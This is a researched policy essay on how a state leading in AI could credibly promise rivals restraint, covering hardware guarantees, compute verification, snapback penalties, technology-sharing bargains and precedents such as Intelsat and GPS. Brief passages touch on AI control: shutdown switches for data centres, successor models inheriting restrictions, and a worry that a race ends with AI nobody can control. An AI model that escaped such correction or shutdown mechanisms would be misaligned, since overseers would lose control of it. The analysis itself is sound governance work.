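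A rival could read these laws but could not attend the secret briefings, so it would have to rely on Congress to object. But if exploiting the lead looked advantageous, a majority in Congress might choose to approve it or repeal the law. New rules about AI weapons might also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States would soon have them. Still, legal limits let more people learn of a plan to exploit the lead early, when one of them might stop it. The United States could also adopt these limits sooner than the other options because they need no new technology.

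### Chips held abroad

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. In Patell and Guest's game, this is the reducible cost, which restrained an aggressive leader when it was large enough. With money, the difficulty is deciding when to return it, because a leader repaid after ten years could wait until then to attack.

Chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a significant number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run its models there over the network, without ever having to bring the chips back. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

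A laggard could check much of this by sending inspectors to count the chips and see whether the host really controlled the site. It would also need to know how many chips the leader had at home, which is much harder to find out.

The deposit would have to be enormous. Suppose the leader keeps 3 million of its 10 million chips abroad and values domination as highly as 5 million chips. Losing those 3 million would not deter it, so it would have to move at least 2 million more. If domination later became worth twice as much, the leader would have to keep all 10 million abroad. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

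The leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on the laggard, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would then provoke the strongest state in the world on another country's behalf, and the laggard might doubt that the host would dare. American companies already run data centres abroad, but agreeing to forfeit the chips in them would be unfamiliar, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such terms today.

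### Weapons that cannot fire first

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons with built-in locks that open only when sensors detect an attack. A rival facing an arsenal of such weapons would have nothing to fear unless it attacked.

A rival would need to be confident that the locks on the leader's weapons worked and that nobody could remove them. The leader could also get around the locks by keeping or building weapons without them, so the rival would have to inspect most of the arsenal. Many nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, which shows that a state can restrict its own weapons. But these locks restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

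Both sides would also have reason to fool the sensors. The leader could feed its own weapons false signs of an attack to unlock them, and the rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest point out that, when negotiating what counts as an attack, each side would favour criteria it secretly knew how to fake.

A weapon that follows a simpler rule is harder to fool. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, and it would need only its location to do so. But it could not then be used to retaliate against that country, and a nuclear state would be reluctant to give that up. Active shields are still only an idea, and progress may be slow. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious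 effort.

### Automatic penalties and the Iranian snapback

A leader could agree that if it launched a first strike, some of its key assets would stop working. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect the strike. They cite the "snapback" of sanctions in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a precedent.

Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If any participant later notified the Council of a serious failure to comply, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but after such a notice any permanent member could bring back the old ones by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

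The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The deal's snapback mechanism could only restore UN sanctions on Iran, so it provided no remedy for the US withdrawal. Iran's only recourse was to abandon its own commitments, which it did in stages from 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but nearly all the other Security Council members held that it had lost that right by leaving.

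France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and inspectors' lack of access, which had worsened after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

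The trigger worked as its designers intended, because Iran's friends on the Council could not stop it. But not every state applied the penalty. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions, while Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the result. Iran ended an inspections agreement it had made only weeks earlier.

The snapback therefore suggests that the decision to punish can be made automatic, but the punishment itself still depended on governments willing to carry it out. It is also a poor model for restraining a leader, because it threatened the weaker party, while the strongest one left the agreement without any automatic penalty. A similar mechanism aimed at the United States would need to withhold something Americans buy from abroad, such as Dutch chip-making machines, and the suppliers would have to be willing to stop selling.

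Nobody has yet built a data-centre switch that would disable the leader's computers if it struck first. Such a switch would not depend on governments being willing to punish the leader, but it would have to identify a first strike correctly, and a rival could forge signs of one to trigger the shutdown. The leader would be foolish to accept a severe penalty without some way to cancel a false alarm, yet it could use the same override to escape a penalty it deserved. A temporary shutdown would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

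### Chips that enforce agreed limits

A more developed proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor checks what the main chip does against agreed rules. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, the device disables itself.

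The processor could confirm that the chip had been used within the rules, and governments would then have to punish any violation themselves. It could also block forbidden work, such as a training run above a certain size or one that continued before the model had passed its safety tests. The rules would arrive as software updates, and several parties would have to approve each one. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggest an international body whose members would vote on the updates. Ammann helped write the flexHEG reports, so she is describing her own proposal.

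A leader could bind itself by putting these devices on its own chips. It could not then lift the restrictions alone, and a rival with a vote on updates could see which rules applied. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the hardware would not stop a country that can produce its own chips from making new ones without the devices, so inspectors would also have to watch the factories.

Parts of the technology exist. iPhones contain a separate security processor, and tamper-resistant enclosures have protected specialised encryption chips for over 20 years. But a complete device secure enough for rival governments might take several years to develop, and companies would then have to put it in millions of chips.

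### Which ways of checking are ready?

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that a computation leaves no comparable physical trace. A visitor to a data centre therefore cannot tell what its chips did last month. The six approaches described by Baker and colleagues address this problem in different ways.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
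|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the programs and data it used | Limited versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with what the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Meters show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers repeat random parts of the declared job | Researchers still need better ways to estimate the work and detect faked results |
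| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors ask staff about agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| Intelligence work | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

Suppose a company declares a training job that should keep its chips busy for 60 days, but the sensors show 90 days of heavy use. Inspectors would ask the company to account for the other 30. This method is imprecise, though. If its margin of error were 5%, a country with a million chips could conceal the work of 50,000. Baker and colleagues therefore think it suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

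Security features inside the chip could be much more exact, but Baker and colleagues list several that researchers broke on small budgets. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Designers usually can't repair such hardware flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

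Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They judge that rules for computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. New features built into chips would take several years to spread, but devices attached outside the chip might need only several months of focused work. Several months seems plausible for the devices alone but too short for a whole system. Baker and colleagues calculate that precise checks could require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Harack and colleagues also admit that many questions about the cost and speed of their network scheme remain open.

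The two reports also disagree about how far an agreement could rely on people to report violations. Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme could in principle detect any large violation on its own, since hundreds of people work on a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable to support an agreement alone. A state could pick a small, loyal team, and it would need fewer people as AI took over more of the research.

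AI verification is still a young field. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper published a month before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) still discusses what new tools could achieve.

### Can a state prove that it has no secret system?

A leader can show inspectors a data centre that follows the rules, but it cannot show them that it has no others. Inspectors could track chips from manufacture to destruction and check a random sample to confirm that each is where its owner says it is. For chips already in use, they would start with the manufacturers' sales records. Aarne and Petrie think this would account for most of these chips, because a fairly small number of companies own the majority. But governments can press companies to falsify records, and Aarne and Petrie accept that nobody could conclusively rule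 out a secret government data centre.

A cheat would choose whichever route the inspectors covered worst. If they had a 90% chance of detecting forbidden work in a declared data centre but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the cheat would build a hidden one and face about a 20% chance of detection. Three independent methods, each with a 20% chance of finding the hidden site, would raise the chance of detection to about 49%. Building a data centre underwater might hide it from satellites, for example, but the cheat would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and its staff might talk.

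How much certainty the laggard needs depends on what a small secret system could do. If dangerous models need hundreds of thousands of chips, the laggard can tolerate a few thousand going undetected. That number falls as developers find ways to do the same work with less computing. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defences, and don't expect it to hold back any particular capability indefinitely.

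### Showing compliance without showing secrets

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues remark that a verification scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. This could be a problem for AI, where the most valuable secret is often what needs to be checked.

Harack and colleagues would handle this with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. As the leader's computers work, they produce short codes, or fingerprints, from the data and programs they use. These codes reveal nothing about the contents. Later the leader sends the actual data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there confirm that it matches the fingerprints, run the rival's tests on it, and release only the results. Neither side sees the other's material, so the rival's tests can stay secret too.

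Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties give encrypted data to an agreed program and see only its output. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. According to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, these proofs still require too much computation for large AI models, except in narrow uses.

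Limiting the output protects the model well. A thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 1,000 bits, whereas the weights of a large model take up trillions. But the results themselves can be sensitive. A government might not want a rival to know that its best model had failed a test of cyber defence. Both sides would also have to agree where to put the neutral centre, since whoever controlled the territory could take it over if the agreement collapsed.

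### Could a bound system help to build an unbound one?

AI systems already help developers build the next generation of AI systems. Even if the leader proved that its current model would never help attack another state, it might use that model to build a successor with no such limit.

Patell and Guest consider a rule that a model may help with AI development only if its successor will carry the same restrictions, including this rule. The rule would have to survive every generation. If each model had a 95% chance of passing it on intact, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If it did last, developers would lose the ability to correct a model whose aims turned out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

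Hardware restrictions partly solve the problem, because they would apply to any new model the leader trained on the same chips. But the leader could ask a bound system for help with something that looked harmless, such as new materials or better sensors, and let an ordinary weapons laboratory use the results. A ban wide enough to prevent this would also block much useful science. Of the three obstacles, this one has the least developed solutions, and it matters most if the leader expects to stay ahead for many years.

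### Who controls the checking tools?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over what it called back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. A back door is a hidden way to enter or control a device. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed out that American politicians wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

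Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could use them too. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that was designed to let the government decrypt messages and turned out to have security flaws.

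The accusation does not show that a back door existed, and China had a commercial reason to make it, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not disprove it by denying it. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The fear also had some basis in American politics, because the proposed Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would require advanced American chips to include a way to verify their location.

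Reber's argument raises another problem for flexHEGs. A chip that stops working when someone breaks the rules has something very like a kill switch, even if several governments must agree to use it. A rival that suspected a hidden switch in an ordinary chip would hardly be reassured by an American device that openly included one.

The parties could publish the design so that anyone can look for faults in it. Several open projects, such as OpenTitan, already do this for security chips. But experts can miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Publishing the design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

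Designing the device together would deal with the first of those worries better, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other, making a deliberate flaw harder to slip in. But it would take longer and reveal some of each side's methods to the other. If the two sides could not work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would run only when both processors gave the same answer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Either side could still sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a different answer, so neither would want to depend on this arrangement for its whole industry.

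Under any design, inspectors would have to examine what the factory produced. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. This would give a 63% chance of catching at least one tampered device if a cheat had tampered with 1,000, but a 0.1% chance if the cheat had tampered with only one. Sampling is therefore a fair defence against secret training runs, which need many chips, but almost useless against the theft of a model, which might need only one.

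A third party could run the inspections so that the leader would not see everything the inspectors found. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose methods Krawec (2026) reviews one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on independent checks of advanced AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. But Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The leader is likely to have the best intelligence services. An independent inspectorate would probably still depend on the leader for tips, and perhaps for equipment.

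The most promising tools for reassuring a rival are probably simple devices outside the AI chips. The two sides could design them together, and Harack and colleagues think both could verify them because older factories could make them. The devices would give the rival better evidence about the leader's declared data centres than a published law or an Nvidia chip could, but no evidence about what the leader was doing elsewhere.

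## Can the leader buy cooperation by sharing technology?

A leader whose promises of restraint are hard to believe could instead offer its rival something valuable. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used game theory to show that a leader can sometimes keep a laggard out of a race by sharing technology, even when it could not credibly promise to keep paying cash. The title refers to the nuclear bargain, in which states that give up the bomb may receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

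### How the bargain works

In the model, a leader and a laggard each decide every period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A state earns more from a discovery it has alone than from one it shares. At some point, which neither state knows in advance, one more discovery brings *transformative AI*, a breakthrough large enough to change the balance between them. The state that gets there first gains from then on, and the other loses.

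Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard restarts its research, the deal ends for good and both states race.

The leader can then be sure of reaching transformative AI first. The laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for the research. Both have fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new designs and the laggard gets designs that already work.

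### Why cash can fail

A made-up example shows the difference between sharing and paying. In the first year, the laggard's return to the race would cost the leader 8, so the leader is willing to pay 5 to keep it out. Racing from the start would be worth a total of 18 to the laggard, so it would accept 5 a year instead if it expected at least four payments.

If the leader pays the laggard 5 a year in cash to stop its research, the leader continues its own and the gap grows. The laggard becomes less of a threat as it falls further behind. The leader would lose 6 if the laggard resumed research in the second year, 2 if it resumed in the third, and nothing if it resumed later. The leader therefore pays for the first two years but stops in the third, when it would be paying 5 to avoid a loss of 2. By then the laggard has received 10 and is too far behind to win. The laggard can foresee this, so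 it refuses the deal at the start.

Changing the size of the payments would not help, because even if the leader paid everything it stood to lose each year, the laggard would get only 16. A single large payment in advance would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Now suppose that the leader hands over technology worth 5 a year. The gap stays the same, and so does the threat.

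| Year | Cash: cost to the leader if the laggard returns | Does the leader pay 5? | Sharing: cost to the leader if the laggard returns | Does the leader share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | No | 8 | Yes |

In the tenth year the leader would still be giving up 5 to avoid losing 8. The deal enforces itself, because the laggard would have its own reasons to impose the penalty if the leader broke it. That is an advantage over a public promise, which voters or foreign governments might not bother to enforce.

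Cash can work when discoveries come slowly, because the gap then takes so long to widen that the laggard can expect many years of payments, and for some values in the model cash works where sharing doesn't. Sharing does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away. Ordinary AI progress is quick at present, but researchers disagree sharply about whether transformative AI is far away. A laggard that thought it was close would expect only a few deliveries of technology before the deal ended.

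### How far behind should the laggard be?

In the model, a larger lead always makes a race less likely if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a laggard with no hope of winning has little reason to compete. When discoveries are valuable enough to justify research on their own, even a distant laggard continues its research, and a deal may then be possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

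Suppose again that the leader offers technology worth 5 a year. These figures, too, are made up.

| How far behind the laggard is | Yearly cost to the leader if it races | Yearly value of racing to the laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 7 | The laggard refuses and races |
| 7 months | 8 | 4 | Both accept the deal |
| 18 months | 3 | 1 | The leader refuses to share, and the laggard races |

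If the leader is only two months ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race in exchange for shared technology. If the lead is 18 months, the laggard would gladly accept that deal, but the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to offer it.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If losing became worse, the distant laggard's attempt to catch up might reduce the leader's payoff by 6 a year instead of 3, and the leader would now be willing to share. The laggard would accept as long as racing was still worth less than 5 a year to it. But if ordinary discoveries became valuable enough, one side or the other would refuse however far behind the laggard was. By contrast, a leader that badly fears accidents may share with even the most distant laggard so that the laggard stops experimenting.

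The United States is about six to eight months ahead of China in models. The theory has no scale in months, so nobody can say whether that gap falls in the workable range. A country can also lead in AI in more than one way. The research organisation RAND has modelled when a temporary lead becomes a lasting limit on a rival, tracking differences in the quality of technology, in how widely each economy uses it and in hardware. Stafford and Trager's bargain holds only the gap in knowledge steady. If the leader shared its methods but kept building data centres ten times faster, the laggard would know how to race but lack the machines. The threat would then fall below 5, and the deal would fail in the same way as a cash payment. A bargain over AI would probably have to include sharing chips or limiting the leader's own supply.

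### What if each side can hide its work?

Stafford and Trager also found that neither side needs a perfect way to check on the other. They studied a laggard that does research in secret and, separately, a leader that conceals its discoveries.

A laggard that cheats by secretly doing its own research still receives the leader's technology, so it can't fall further behind, and with luck it might win. But it has to fund the research, it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident might expose it. If transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely, cheating isn't worthwhile, even if the leader has no inspectors. If transformative AI is close, cheating may be worthwhile, so the leader will expect it and refuse to share.

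When the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard cannot demand an old discovery each time the leader makes a new one. The two sides can instead agree on a timetable, such as one delivery every six months. The laggard can easily check that the leader is complying, because it knows whether a delivery has arrived. But discoveries come at irregular intervals, and after a run of bad luck the leader might have nothing left that the laggard lacks. The laggard could not tell this from cheating, so the deal would collapse even though neither side had cheated.

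In each of these cases, only one side is unable to see what the other is doing, but real governments would each have a partial view. How much secret work they could tolerate depends on how fast it could change the balance of power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of a possible pause by the two leading AI powers, concludes that an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A leader that would need a year to respond to a hidden project would have to find it much sooner than one that could respond in a month.

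The bargain also doesn't commit the leader to restraint. It lets the leader reach transformative AI first and then stop sharing. In the model, the laggard then suffers a fixed loss whose size everyone knew from the start. A real laggard would have to guess what the leader would do to it, and the worse the treatment it expects, the more reason it has to keep racing. Sharing can therefore make the leader's promise to supply technology believable for years, but it gives the laggard no way to constrain the leader afterwards.

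### Intelsat: a shared system with American control

The United States has led two services that other countries came to rely on, one for satellite communications and one for navigation. The first, Intelsat, was an international organisation that owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members received free access to the inventions and technical data, as well as satellite service and a return on their investment.

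Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, at first measured by its international telephone traffic. Members contributed capital, and so held ownership, in roughly the same proportions. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision required 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. On some of these decisions the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so with their votes the United States no longer needed European support.

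The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system. In return, Washington promised to renegotiate. From 1973, new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Comsat, the American company that had managed the network, handed management over to Intelsat by 1979. The new agreements also included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the first agreements had ruled out. By the late 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

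The United States kept its word about renegotiating, which is a point in favour of such promises. But when France and West Germany wanted an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, it insisted that they not use the satellite commercially in competition with Intelsat. They accepted, and the satellite went up in 1974. The episode helped convince allies who had been content to share the US-led Intelsat network that they could not depend on American launches. This strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

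The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allies, giving each country one vote. Intelsat votes followed international telephone traffic, so the Soviet Union would have had very few. Forethought points out that most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so Moscow had little need of an international system, and Intersputnik stayed small. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1971 to move their hotline to satellites, but they set up one link through Intelsat and another through Soviet satellites, so that neither depended wholly on the other's equipment.

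Intelsat is fairly good evidence that a leader can share an important technology with allies and accept a declining share of control. It also shows that the leader's interest may not last. The United States had wanted Intelsat to bring it a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and Intelsat faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

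### GPS: a promise that the United States has kept

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military satellite network whose signals let any receiver work out its position. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Ronald Reagan then announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free once it was ready. In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, that the service would stay free for the foreseeable future and that it would give at least six years' notice before ending it.

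Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal worse than the military one, adding errors that could put a user's position out by as much as 100 metres. President Bill Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold. He or a successor could have switched the errors back on, so the government announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. This is a rare real example of what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It was only partial, because when Clinton ended the errors he also said that the United States could deny the signal to a particular region if its security required it.

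Washington has kept its promise of free access for decades, and other powers have built their own systems anyway:

- The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its GLONASS system in 1982, before Reagan's announcement, because its armed forces would not rely on an American signal. The network decayed in the poverty of the late 1990s. Russia then paid to restore it, reaching full coverage again in 2011, although GPS cost nothing.
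- China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000 and completed a worldwide system in 2020. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that China had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the GPS signal failed. Nobody has confirmed this, but no army planning for a war over Taiwan would want the United States to control its navigation.
- The European Union began offering services from its Galileo satellites in 2016. It wanted a system under civilian control that the American armed forces could not switch off, and it wanted the business for European industry. In 2001 the Pentagon had urged NATO's defence ministers to oppose the project.

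These governments still wanted a fallback despite GPS's long record of good service, because the United States might withdraw it in a crisis, when they would need it most. GPS remains useful alongside their systems. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their signals compatible, and most smartphones now use several of the networks together. A laggard may well accept the leader's technology and still build its own. That is a good result for navigation, but a poor one if the offer was meant to stop the laggard from building.

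GPS was also easier to trust than most AI services would be. The satellites broadcast to everyone without identifying who receives the signal, so the United States can't cut off one customer in peacetime without disrupting service for that customer's neighbours. A company that runs an AI model knows who its customers are and can close an account in seconds.

### What would the AI proposals share?

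*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) describes three things governments could share: resources such as chips, access to AI systems, or profits. Sharing profits has the same weaknesses as paying cash. Access usually means that the customer sends requests over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This is useful, but it teaches the customer little about how to build a model, so the gap can keep growing. Sharing resources, and above all knowledge, would instead keep the laggard able to return to the race.

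The existing proposals lean towards access. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommends an "entente" of democracies, an idea he borrows from RAND. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Rivals could therefore join only after conceding. Amodei does not specify whether they would get their own models and chips or just the use of them. Anthropic similarly mentioned "the need for democracies to keep the lead" in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

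The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". His main worry is that a race to build AI more capable than people would end with nobody able to control it. A simpler problem for the rivals is that the entente would weaken them before making its offer, so by then they would be unable to punish the coalition for withdrawing it.

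In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, proposes a more detailed offer. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. Most states willing to follow the rules could join, though he leaves open whether only democracies should qualify. Members might choose cheap access to advanced models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and software.

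Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also relies on chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. He also proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would train the largest models at heavily protected sites. Agreements with adversaries come in the last of the project's five phases.

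Plans modelled on Intelsat give allies more control. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which tentatively sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

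The plan also guards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut all of them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

China could buy a stake and join as an ordinary member, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. A country that stayed outside could still receive cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, provided it stopped training the most advanced models. These terms come close to the full guarantee a laggard would want. But the founders, mostly American allies, would hold the switches and the parts of the key, so China would have votes if it invested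 but no means of its own to stop the project if the founders turned against it.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government supports selected packages with finance and diplomacy. The government wants other countries to rely on American AI rather than its adversaries' AI, so the programme is not meant to bring China in. Customers may own the hardware, but they would depend on American companies for models, updates and new chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended further data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to prevent either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

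| Proposal | May rivals join? | What would they receive? | Could the leader cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | Yes, after giving up the contest | "Benefits", in a form he leaves open | Probably |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Most states that comply, perhaps only democracies | Mainly access, computing capacity or money | Yes, by expelling them |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Only in its last phase | Chips, for countries with certified rules | New chips, yes |
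| Forethought's Intelsat plan | Yes, but not as founders | Votes and equity for investors, restricted access for others | Yes, if enough founders agreed |
| American AI Exports Program | It is not intended for them | Hardware, with models and support from American companies | Support and new chips, yes |

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that both governments back a single laboratory from the beginning. This would remove the technological gap between them, at least inside the laboratory, so there would be no need to trade technology for restraint. Another proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let investors around the world buy shares in the leading AI companies. Shares are a claim on profits, so foreign owners would have to trust the companies' home government not to confiscate them. The proposal includes measures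 meant to reduce this risk.

### Should the laggard be able to walk away?

O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. He wants benefits that remain safe even if the recipient defects. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader keeps sharing technology because the recipient could defect. These aims conflict, because making it harder for the recipient to resume racing makes the leader safer but also gives it less reason to keep its promise.

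In the earlier example, access that the leader could switch off might be worth the same 5 a year to the laggard, but by the third year the leader would lose only 2 if the laggard returned to the race. If the leader instead shared a complete copy of its best model, the laggard would catch up at once, its chance of winning would rise, and it might well decide to race.

The nuclear precedent partly supports both worries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to. Trager's *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a robust debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Nuclear suppliers could at least distinguish a power reactor from a bomb, but an AI model that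 designs medicines may also be good at cyberattacks, so it is harder to share one use and withhold the other.

A leader could share older technology on a timetable, handing over each model once it is, say, a year old. This is a reasonable compromise for countries further behind than China, but the leader has the least reason to offer those countries anything. Year-old models would be worth little to China, which is already less than a year behind the United States, so the leader would have to offer it something newer or scarcer.

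### Can a supplier turn its network into a weapon?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give laggards a strong reason to refuse the leader's offer of technology. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks for money and information tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or shut an opponent out (the *chokepoint effect*).

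Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. It reconnected them under the 2015 nuclear deal. In November 2018, after the United States had left the deal, SWIFT cut off a number of them again, even though Iran had kept its side of the deal and European governments wanted the banks to stay connected.

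The supplier of an AI service can both see the questions that a foreign ministry or a chip designer sends to it and stop answering them. For chips, Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in making those used for AI, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. He considers this concentration useful for enforcing rules, but a laggard might reasonably see it as a reason not to depend on those companies.

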